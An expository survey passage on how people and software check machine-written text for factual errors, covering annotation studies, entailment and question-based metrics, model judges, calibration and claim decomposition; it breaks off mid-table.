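Annotators can't skip a sentence if they have to give a verdict on every one. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, used this approach on 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. The annotator sees a highlighted sentence, the rest of the summary and the article. They first decide whether the sentence agrees with the article and, if it doesn't, choose the type of error. The examples below assume an article about how the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019.

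| FRANK error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the vaccine |
| Entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They" appears with nobody for it to refer to |
| Discourse link | Two events appear in the wrong order |
| Outside the article | China has begun trials of another vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning |

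FRANK has no error type for self-contradiction. On whether a sentence was sound, the three annotators had a kappa of 0.58, and on average 91 percent of them sided with the majority. With three people and two options, that figure can't fall below 67 percent, and 91 percent implies that they were unanimous on about 73 percent of sentences. They agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 even for sentences that all three had rejected. The majority verdict matched an expert's much better, with a kappa of 0.86. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried ratings of whole summaries in a pilot study, but agreement was lower.

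People check text well when the errors are plain and they have the source. In a further LongEval experiment, the researchers changed a name or introduced a negation in 50 clauses and left another 50 alone. They also adjusted the surrounding text so that no contradiction would reveal the change. Annotators classified 93 percent of the clauses correctly, at a median of 41 seconds each. Automatically highlighting relevant passages in the source sped up work on the first few clauses but brought no overall gain. Most annotators said they needed to read the whole source anyway, a story of about 5,000 words.

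Paying annotators to read whole novels just to check summaries would be far too expensive, so *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) hired people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. Fourteen readers covered 26 books, with five machine-written summaries of each. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 atomic claims, following earlier work such as FActScore. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave reasons, and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

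Even these readers needed about 11 hours to check a book's summaries, or between five and six minutes a claim. About half of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, to reject the claim that one character confronts another, a reader has to know that no such scene occurs anywhere in the book, and has no passage to quote as evidence. Readers also complained in their general comments that summaries left out crucial events, which a claim-by-claim check cannot record because it covers only the claims a summary makes.

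Costs vary widely:

| Text | Unit | Checkers per text | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| News paragraph (Scarecrow) | Any stretch of text | 10 | $3.50 each, or $35 a paragraph |
| Basketball story | Any stretch of text | 3 | About $30 a story, with fees |
| News summary (FRANK) | Sentence | 3 | 50 percent above the average US minimum wage |
| Story or article summary (LongEval) | Clause | 3 | $15 to $20 an hour |
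| Book summary (FABLES) | Atomic claim | 1 | $40 a summary |

Checking only some of the pieces takes less work. LongEval ranked summaries using a random half of the clauses, and the ranking stayed close to the full one, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation, like Spearman's) of 0.78 to 0.89. That is acceptable for estimating how many errors a text has, but it works poorly for finding them, since a random half will contain only about half of the errors.

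### Why readers miss errors

Readers repair a text as they read, often without noticing. In FRANK, when two annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7 percent of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article know who "they" are, and so don't notice that the summary doesn't identify them. The annotators had been warned about this in their instructions.

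Readers can also miss contradictions. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many didn't notice the conflict. When later asked to recall the text, those readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch attribute this to readers trusting too much in their overall interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. On this account, the readers understand text in the normal way but give too much weight to statements that seem important. Fluent machine-written prose probably worsens the problem by making a coherent interpretation easy to form.

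Warning readers does not solve the problem. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein explicitly told readers to look for contradictions. Some readers still missed contradictions between adjacent sentences and rated their own understanding as high. *Text validation* describes another experiment, in which people judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions, people handled the inconsistent items about as accurately as the consistent ones. They had taken in the information but had not used it to judge consistency. A checker may therefore do better with a specific question, such as "How many patients enrolled?", than with "Is this paragraph consistent?"

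The texts in these experiments were short, and contradictions many pages apart are even harder to notice. Judging claims one at a time doesn't help people find them. If the evidence doesn't cover enrolment, a checker may mark both 412 and 380 in the trial example as "cannot verify" and miss that they contradict each other.

Unfamiliar subjects and limited time cause further misses. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in checking "deep research" reports, which AI agents write after searching the web and reading many sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check. In a pilot study, a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about a neighbouring branch. Attention also declined over long sessions. Adding a second annotator helped less than expected,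 because people slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first.

### Experts on research reports

In their main study, Huang and colleagues tried to give annotators the best chance of checking reports accurately. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field, such as control theory or public health. Each expert wrote six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which corresponds to five experts. The researchers sampled about 40 sentences from each report, favouring sentences that were important or likely to be wrong. The experts labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted or inconclusive based on the wider literature, not only the sources the report cited.

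The researchers hid 143 sentences with known answers among the others. Of these, 23 were genuine sentences they had confirmed, and 120 contained a planted error. One planted error swapped the findings of two cited papers. Another changed a rate of one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third presented a factor that was "among" those linked to better listening scores as the main one. The experts knew that there was a hidden test, and they had to pass it to receive full payment.

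They classified only 60.8 percent of the known-answer sentences correctly, despite high confidence in their labels. Most of these sentences were false, so the figure mainly reflects missed errors. If answers were scored only on whether a sentence is supported, someone who marked every sentence as unsupported would have scored 84 percent.

This result contrasts sharply with the 93 percent in LongEval, but the tasks were very different. LongEval's annotators compared a clause with one story they had read. The experts had to find the evidence themselves, and many of the planted errors were subtler than a changed name.

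The experts then went through three rounds of a process Huang and colleagues call Audit-then-Score. In each round, an AI agent checks the same sentences and, where it disagrees with the current label, submits its own verdict with evidence. The expert changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger than the reasons for the existing one. The next round starts from the updated labels and uses a stronger agent. Accuracy on the known-answer sentences rose to about 80 percent after the first round, 86 percent after the second and 90.9 percent after the third.

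The initial labeling took 65.5 percent of the experts' time. The three audit rounds took 21.1, 7.7 and 5.7 percent, as the number of sentences needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then to 247 and 182.

### Do the agents sway the experts?

An obvious objection is that people who read a model's arguments may come to agree with the model whether or not it is right. The labels would then converge on the model's opinions, and rising agreement would look like rising accuracy. The known-answer sentences allow a partial test. These are the results of the first audit, converted from percentages to numbers of sentences:

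| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Sentences | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent persuaded experts to change a correct label in 4 of 23 cases, so its influence is real but fairly weak. If the experts had copied the agent, they would have labeled 104 sentences correctly, or 73 percent. They labeled 115 correctly, so they must have used some of their own judgment.

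The last row shows a different weakness. When the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is no dispute, so nobody rechecks the label. Audits can only remove errors that some agent catches, so errors that both people and models miss will remain in the labels.

The test may also understate the pull. It covers only the first and weakest agent, and a stronger one may argue more persuasively when it is wrong. The planted errors also have definite answers, while many ordinary claims are open to interpretation, which leaves more room for persuasion. Because 84 percent of the known-answer set is false, experts who merely became more suspicious after reading the agents' criticisms would have improved their scores. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time rechecking its labels without seeing any agent's arguments.

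As a precaution, Huang and colleagues did not tell the experts how good each agent was, and warned them that both the agents and the experts' own labels contained mistakes. About a month later, the experts re-labeled the ordinary sentences and matched their earlier decisions 92.7 percent of the time. However, they could see all the agents' arguments again, so this shows that their opinions were stable but doesn't show that they were independent of the agents.

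For future updates, Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly AI auditors, bringing experts back for periodic checks and whenever changes exceed 5 percent of the labels. In their tests, an AI agent that judged between its own verdicts and another agent's was more accurate than the other agent alone. This is encouraging, but it doesn't address errors that all the agents share.

### The benchmark and its verifier

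The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, contains 944 claims from 20 reports. Each claim has a label and the reasons for it, so that others can challenge the label. Excluding the planted errors, 27 percent of the claims in the test portion were unsupported.

Huang and colleagues also built a checker, DeepFact-Eval, which served as the agent in the second and third rounds. It reads the whole report to interpret a claim, writes search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then uses detailed questions to examine each document, since a summary may omit a condition that determines the verdict. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

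Running on GPT-4.1 and checking one claim at a time, it correctly classified 83.4 percent of the test claims as supported or unsupported. Huang and colleagues report that this was 14.3 points higher than the best earlier research agent and 24.9 points higher than the best conventional fact-checker. The conventional checkers scored between 52.5 and 58.5 percent. Accepting every claim would have scored slightly higher than the best of them, since about 59 percent of the test claims are supported. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost from $1.16 to $0.21 a claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3 percent. With GPT-5, accuracy on single claims was 87.2 percent.

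The size of DeepFact-Eval's lead over rival agents is less certain, because its arguments helped shape the labels and most of its rivals had no such input. The labels may still be correct, but the score is not an independent test.

### What wrong labels do to a benchmark

Most benchmarks rest on labels that people assigned once and nobody revisited. Suppose that a share a of these labels is correct, that a detector's true accuracy is d, and that the two make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no task, the detector's measured accuracy is then:

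measured accuracy = a × d + (1 − a) × (1 − d)

With labels that are 90.9 percent correct, detectors with true accuracies of 70 and 90 percent would score about 66 and 83 percent. With labels that are 60.8 percent correct, they would score about 54 and 59 percent, and a perfect detector would score only 61 percent. Bad labels therefore hide most of the difference between a mediocre detector and a good one. If the detector makes the same mistakes as the annotators, its score will be too high instead.

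The 60.8 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for every human-labeled dataset, because it comes from five experts checking difficult claims in a set made up mostly of planted errors. But other datasets also show signs of unreliable labels. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels sampled from ExpertQA, an existing collection of expert-labeled answers. Some of the disputed sentences were not factual claims. Experts re-labeled 30 of the others without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They were free to use language models in their research, so they may share some of DeepFact-Eval's biases.

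Some of the labelling errors in SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, can be found by reading the abstract. One claim, that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", is labelled as supported. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its figures for one rare mutation suggest a higher risk. Of the 29 SciFact labels that differed from DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, Huang and colleagues judged that 12 did not follow from the evidence supplied.

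## Checking a text against its source

The LongEval experiment showed that people can check clauses against a source accurately but slowly. Software can make the same comparison much faster when a model has written from a known source, such as an article to summarise or a set of retrieved documents. The comparison measures only whether the text is faithful to its source, so a text that repeats an error from the source still passes.

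To follow the methods through the trial example, suppose the source consists of two sentences:

> The trial enrolled 412 patients. The treatment cut deaths by 12 percent.

The first sentence of the model's paragraph gives 412 patients and 62 percent, the second gives two years and nine hospitals, and the third gives 380 patients with no withdrawals.

### Scoring pairs of sentences

Researchers first tried giving entailment models the whole source and the whole summary. This worked badly, largely because the models had been trained on pairs of single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. The entailment model still gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary.

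Their method, also called SummaC, compares sentences instead:

1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair. Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j.
3. For each output sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average the results over the N output sentences.

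score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the trial example, neither source sentence supports any of the three output sentences, so all three maxima should be low. The source contradicts the 62 percent but doesn't mention the nine hospitals, and the score doesn't distinguish between these two cases. When Laban and colleagues added the probability of contradiction to their best version, its balanced accuracy fell from 74.4 to 74.0 percent.

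The formula has the same form as BERTScore's precision, with sentences in place of tokens, and its averaging hides errors in the same way. In the example from *SummaC*, the three summary sentences have maximum scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The third sentence is plainly unsupported, but the average is 0.67. In a longer text, one error barely changes the average. A text with 49 sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 averages 0.96, which is higher than an error-free text whose 50 sentences all score 0.95.

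Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would reveal a single unsupported sentence, but Laban and colleagues found that it reduced balanced accuracy from 72.1 to 68.8 percent. Under this rule, if an entailment model mistakenly gives one sentence a low score, the whole text gets a low score. If a model gives low scores to 5 percent of supported sentences, about 64 percent of fully supported 20-sentence texts will contain at least one low-scoring sentence. An editor can instead ignore the overall score and read the lowest-scoring sentences.

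When the source is split into sentences, a correct output sentence may not be supported by any one of them. For example, "The trial enrolled 412 patients and cut deaths by 12 percent" may combine two source sentences, neither of which entails it alone. A later method, AlignScore, uses larger pieces. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each output sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's best score and averages those scores. This usually keeps neighbouring source sentences together, but it still separates facts from distant parts of the source, and a single error still has little effect on the average when the output is long.

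Splitting helps some entailment models more than others. With a model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, SummaC's balanced accuracy was 56.4 percent when it compared whole texts and 70.3 percent when it compared individual sentences. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with passages from revised Wikipedia articles, it was 72.1 percent either way. The 74.4 percent came from a version that replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores an output sentence receives. That was five points better than any earlier method on the same six sets of news summaries.

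### Comparing answers from both texts

Another approach turns the output into a quiz. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a version called QAGS:

1. Pick out names and noun phrases in the output, such as "62 percent".
2. Have one model write a question that each phrase answers.
3. Have another model answer every question twice, once from the output and once from the source.
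4. Score each pair of answers by the words they share, using F1, and average the scores.

For the trial paragraph, the questions and answers might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the output | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By how much did the treatment cut deaths? | 62 percent | 12 percent | 0.5 |
| At how many hospitals did the trial run? | Nine | No answer | 0 |
| How many patients enrolled? | 412 or 380 | 412 | 1 or 0 |

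A table like this is more useful to an editor than a single score, because it shows the doubtful detail and what the source has instead. But it also shows weaknesses in the scoring. The wrong percentage gets half marks because both answers contain the word "percent", while "an eighth" would get nothing. A later method, Q², reduces this problem by using an entailment model to compare the answers.

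The last row shows how a self-contradiction can hide an error. The program may generate the question from the 380 in the final sentence, then find the answer 412 in the first sentence. Because 412 matches the source, the program misses the incorrect 380.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions generated from the source, to test whether the output leaves out anything important. Their score combines two parts:

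- Precision is the average F1 between the answers in the output and the answers from the source, for questions generated from the output.
- Recall is the share of questions generated from the source that the output can answer, with more weight on important questions.

The final score is the F1 of precision and recall. Counting omissions makes the score worse at detecting errors, because an omission can be a serious fault but isn't a false statement. On one set of news summaries, the full score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of consistency, while precision alone had 0.465.

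How well QAGS correlated with human judgments depended on the kind of summary. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its correlation was 0.545, compared with 0.287 for ROUGE-1. On one-sentence BBC summaries, which reword the article more freely, the correlation was 0.175 for QAGS and 0.132 for ROUGE-1. Generating and answering questions is also slow. On the same graphics card, Laban and colleagues processed about 430 documents a minute with SummaC and 23 with the question-based QuestEval.

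### Reading the source and the claim together

A checker that reads the whole source alongside a claim can combine facts from several sentences and work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early checker of this kind, FactCC, which takes a source document and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the document.

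Few labelled examples existed, so the researchers made about a million. For correct examples, they took sentences from news articles and paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. For faulty ones, they negated a sentence or swapped a pronoun, name or number. A replacement number had to come from the same article. In the trial source, this rule could change 12 percent to 412 percent, because 412 appears in the text, but never to 62 percent, which does not. The training data would therefore contain no numbers that were absent from the source article.

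On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74 percent, while the same kind of model trained on standard entailment or fact-checking data scored about 52 percent. The improvement did not carry over well to other data. Laban and colleagues found that FactCC scored 75.9 percent on the same test set but only 59.4 percent on the summaries from FRANK.

MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is a later, inexpensive checker that compares claims with documents. General-purpose language models can also do this without special training. The prompt contains the source, the text and a definition of the error, and the model returns a verdict. For the trial paragraph, a model judge should return "hallucinated", perhaps with a probability of 0.97. The editor won't know which claims led to that verdict unless the prompt includes an instruction to identify them.

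### The TRUE comparison of 2022

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims for fact-checking. In each case, the metric compared the text with its source. These are average AUROCs over nine of the datasets, leaving out two that overlapped with SummaC's training data:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Large entailment model, reading whole texts | 0.815 |
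| SummaC | 0.814 |
| Q² | 0.807 |
| BERTScore | 0.714 |
| QuestEval | 0.714 |
| FactCC | 0.667 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.638 |
| Average of the top three methods' scores | 0.860 |

The large entailment model did as well as SummaC without splitting the text, so splitting seems to have mainly compensated for weaker models. Averaging the scores of the top three methods improved the result because entailment and question answering tend to fail on different texts. But all three methods became less accurate once the source exceeded about 200 tokens, which is only the length of a long paragraph.

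Some of the apparent failures were labeling mistakes. The researchers examined 80 examples that all three methods had misclassified and found that 35 were mislabeled, compared with only 10 in a random sample of 100. As detectors improve, labeling mistakes may therefore account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

### Current judges

The methods in that comparison are now mostly of historical interest. The much more recent *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested five decision models, which are classifiers that choose between fixed answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. The five came from TypeSafe AI, Liquid AI, Cloudflare, Perplexity and OpenAI. The study compared them with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that gave a verdict and its own estimate of the probability.

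The test had 9,852 items covering five types of error. An item could be an answer, a whole document or a chain of reasoning, and some texts appeared under two error types. The last two columns give balanced accuracy.

| Type of error | Items | Faulty items | GPT-6 Sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 1,621 | 344 | 81.6% | 78.9% (Perplexity) |
| Fabrication | 1,616 | 339 | 82.1% | 82.7% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna) |
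| Conflicts with the source or lacks its support | 2,675 | 943 | 82.7% | 82.7% (Perplexity) |
| Contradicts itself | 1,646 | 538 | 77.1% | 73.3% (Perplexity) |
| Breaks an instruction | 2,294 | 1,600 | 78.9% | 71.1% (Perplexity) |

The judges received a source only for the third type. Those items come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, article summaries and data descriptions that six language models wrote using supplied material. Annotators marked every stretch of text that the material contradicted or didn't support.

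Sol and Perplexity's model tied on RAGTruth but tended to make different kinds of mistakes. Sol missed 6 percent of the faulty texts and flagged 29 percent of the sound ones, though some of those false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked. Perplexity's model missed 31 percent of the faulty texts and flagged only 3 percent of the sound ones. This difference matters a great deal when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 texts were faulty and these rates still applied, Sol would catch 47 of the faulty texts and flag about 274 sound ones, so only 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. Perplexity's model would catch 34 and flag about 30 sound ones, so 53 percent of its alarms would be correct. Sol suits someone who has time to recheck about a third of the texts. Otherwise, Perplexity's model is the better choice.

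Perplexity's model and Sol tied overall, but the gap between them also varied widely with which model had written the answers. On answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Perplexity's model scored 54 percent, close to guessing, while Sol scored 80 percent. On answers by the weaker Llama-2 models, Perplexity's model led by 85 percent to 78. All the models that wrote the answers in RAGTruth are several generations old. If better models make errors that are harder to spot, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results, where Sol did better, are the more relevant guide to current text.

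Texts with only one marked error were also harder to catch. Perplexity's model caught 96 percent of the texts with three or more marked errors but only 57 percent of those with one, while Sol caught 99 percent and 91 percent. Of the texts in which annotators had marked only subtle errors, Perplexity's model caught 42 percent and Sol caught 78 percent.

### Planted and natural errors

For known facts and fabrications, the judges had neither a source nor a search engine and relied on what they had learned in training. The items for both types came from FAVABench and HADTest. In FAVABench, people had annotated errors that ChatGPT and Llama made on their own. In HADTest, from the *HAD* study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o had inserted one error into each faulty answer.

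Sol found planted fabrications much more easily than natural ones, with a balanced accuracy of 92.6 percent on HADTest and 68.4 percent on FAVABench. For contradictions of known facts, the figures were 80.4 and 67.3 percent. The collections also differ in other ways, including answer length and subject, so planting may not explain the whole gap. But results on ordinary model output will probably be closer to the lower figures.

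Sol's overall score for contradictions of known facts, 81.6 percent, is higher than its score on either collection. FAVABench supplies most of the faulty texts, and there Sol caught 83 percent of the faulty texts but also flagged 48 percent of the sound ones. HADTest supplies most of the sound texts, and there Sol flagged only 12 percent of them. The pooled score combines a high catch rate from one collection with a low false-alarm rate from the other, so it isn't a good estimate of Sol's accuracy on either kind of text.

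### Confidence and calibration

A judge's probabilities could tell an editor which verdicts to recheck. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of its verdicts at 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

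ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and n is the total. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 0.95 confidence, of which 80 percent are right, and 40 at 0.65, of which 65 percent are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Sol's ECE was 0.157, and its average confidence was 0.16 higher than its accuracy. Four of the decision models did better, with ECEs between 0.083 and 0.136, while GPT-6 Luna did worse, at 0.187. Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88 percent of its verdicts, which included 69 percent of its errors. Those verdicts were therefore only about a fifth less likely to be wrong than its average verdict. High confidence was a better sign of a correct verdict with Cloudflare's model, which gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 25 percent of its verdicts, including 10 percent of its errors.

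Confidence helps in choosing which verdicts to recheck only if it tends to be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every verdict. Liu and colleagues measured how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC, which was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the decision models. That is clearly better than guessing, but many wrong verdicts still have higher confidence than correct ones.

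### Passing doubtful cases to another judge

A model's confidence scores can improve accuracy even when they are only moderately informative. In a confidence cascade, the most accurate decision model judges every text and passes those with its lowest confidence scores to a second model, which can pass some on to a third. For detecting conflicts with a source, the best cascade passed the fifth of texts with the lowest confidence scores from Perplexity's model to TypeSafe AI's model and used no third model.

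Liu and colleagues first chose the share of texts to pass on using the same items on which they measured accuracy, which inflates the result. They then repeated the test, choosing the shares on four fifths of the items and measuring accuracy on the rest. The table reports accuracy from this stricter test and costs based on the providers' list prices.

| Type of error | Cascade's balanced accuracy | Cascade, cost per 1,000 texts | GPT-6 Sol, cost per 1,000 texts |
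|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 81.7% | $0.03 | $2.06 |
| Fabrication | 84.4% | $0.07 | $2.17 |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks its support | 84.2% | $0.05 | $4.10 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | $0.02 | $2.72 |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.4% | $0.06 | $3.71 |

For the first three types, the cascade was more accurate than its best member alone. It was also slightly more accurate than Sol, but the margins were small enough to be chance, so it is best described as matching Sol at 1 to 3 percent of the cost. Simple majority voting among three decision models did worse than the cascade on every type, because two weaker models could outvote the best one.

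The cascade did not help detect self-contradictions. Passing texts on to a second model made the result worse at every share tested, so the best setup was Perplexity's model alone, which scored about four points below Sol. The decision models tended to fail on the same texts, so a second model could correct few errors. Sol scored only 77.7 percent on ContraDoc, the part of the test that uses documents with planted contradictions.

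### Finding the error and fixing it

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed names, numbers and other details in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. They then asked 14 models whether the text contained a hallucination, exactly where it was and what the correct version should be. The models had no source and, in the main test, no web search.

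Models could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a point, so a model that always did so would score 50 percent. The column "Correct when definite" removes that half credit, using the published rates. Location is an F1 score for matching the altered words, and the last column covers only errors that the model had located. These are the results for English:

| Model | Accuracy | Uncertain | Correct when definite | Location F1 | Located errors corrected |
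|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% | 25.4% | 15.0% |

Every model was worse at locating errors than at detecting them. GPT-5.4 judged 71 percent of texts correctly by the benchmark's scoring, but its location score was only 43 percent. The correction figures are higher than the location figures partly because they exclude every error the model failed to locate.

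The scoring also understates the usefulness of cautious models. GPT-5 Mini scored six points lower than GPT-5.4 overall, but it was right more often when it gave a verdict. An editor with time to check the uncertain cases might prefer it, although it would leave more than half of the texts undecided.

In a separate test, every text described an invented person, place or thing. GPT-5 Mini labelled about 93 percent of these texts hallucinated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 93 percent "uncertain". Neither marked any of them as sound. However, the test included no real but obscure subjects, so a model could do well by flagging every unfamiliar subject. Qwen3-8B, which was barely better than guessing on the altered passages, flagged about 95 percent of the texts about invented subjects. Without a source or a search, a judge has little basis for telling an invented subject from a real but obscure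 one. On average, five Qwen3 models were better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in the altered passages when given web search results.

Qiu and colleagues also tested judges on records of AI agents at work. A judge can find errors in these records by comparing the agent's plans, tool calls and conclusions with the user's request and the tools' results. Even with this evidence, the best accuracy was only 72.4 percent in English and 64.6 percent in Chinese. Some of the labels are doubtful, since people who inspected a sample of the planted errors judged about 8 percent of the English ones and 16 percent of the Chinese ones invalid.

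Training on planted errors had mixed effects, much as it had with FactCC. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on their own data. Both models improved on the benchmark but did worse than before on English texts from an outside collection. The researchers suspect that the two sets contain different kinds of error.

The benchmark seems to rank models reliably for ordinary text. Qiu and colleagues also ran all 14 models on naturally occurring hallucinations, and the correlation between the two sets of accuracy scores was 0.95 for English text, 0.87 for Chinese text and only 0.17 for agent records. The text results are therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between judges, but a judge may still catch a different share of natural errors than of planted ones.

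## Splitting a long text into checkable claims

An editor can't locate the errors in a long text from a single verdict on the whole, and even a verdict on each sentence is often too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies by ChatGPT and found that 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Checking several facts at once also makes a wrong verdict more likely. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), an entailment model may accept a whole claim when the evidence strongly supports two parts of it but contradicts a third, because the support can outweigh the contradiction. The usual remedy, decomposition, is to split the text into atomic claims and check each one separately.

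### From a paragraph to a list of claims

A language model usually does the splitting, guided by a prompt with a few worked examples. To give every step something to do, suppose the trial paragraph has one more sentence: "These results from 412 patients will give hope to families everywhere." The procedure has four steps:

1. Split each sentence into atomic claims.
2. Replace pronouns and vague references, so that each claim makes sense on its own.
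3. Drop anything that no evidence could confirm or refute.
4. Remove duplicates, so that a repeated fact counts once.

| Piece after splitting | Change | Final claim |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients | None | The trial enrolled 412 patients |
| The trial cut deaths by 62 percent | None | The trial cut deaths by 62 percent |
| It ran for two years | Replace "it" | The trial ran for two years |
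| It ran at nine hospitals | Replace "it" | The trial ran at nine hospitals |
| 380 patients enrolled | Add what they enrolled in | The trial enrolled 380 patients |
| None of them withdrew | Replace "them" | None of the trial's patients withdrew |
| The results came from 412 patients | Duplicate | – |
| The results will give hope to families | Not verifiable | – |

Six claims remain. In a real report, the second step should also replace "the trial" with the trial's name, because otherwise a search could return a different trial.

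The order of the steps varies. Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, removes unverifiable material and resolves references before it splits anything. It also looks for sentences with more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the context doesn't show which reading is right, Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking claims that the text may not make, but any errors in these sentences are missed unless someone reads them.

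Splitting rarely distorts the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original and 13 that made sense only in context. The model doing the splitting may also correct an error from memory. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found this in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of claims with a FActScore-style prompt, and traced it mainly to prompts that permit corrections. If a report wrongly said 62 percent and the model changed it to the correct 12 percent while splitting, the claim would pass the check and the error would stay in the report.

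### FActScore

Many later methods build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed on biographies. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for a biography of each. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic claims, which human annotators revised. Other annotators then used Wikipedia to label each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 a biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on which system wrote it.

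The score for a text y is the share of its claims that the knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of claims in y, the sum runs over every claim a in A, C is the knowledge source, and 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A system's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it does not refuse.

If C is the two-sentence source from the trial example, it supports only one of the six claims, the one about the 412 patients, so the paragraph scores 17 percent. The formula treats claims that the source contradicts the same as claims it doesn't mention. It also makes three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. These are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia. The second fails for a medical report, where a wrong death rate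 matters much more than a wrong number of hospitals.

In the human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI 71.5. Irrelevant claims counted against a system, and without them PerplexityAI would have scored about 85 percent. All three systems made more errors about obscure people and towards the end of a biography.

The automatic version uses InstructGPT's claims unedited and has a language model judge each one, usually after retrieving passages from Wikipedia. The table compares some of its estimates with the human scores.

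| Who judged the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
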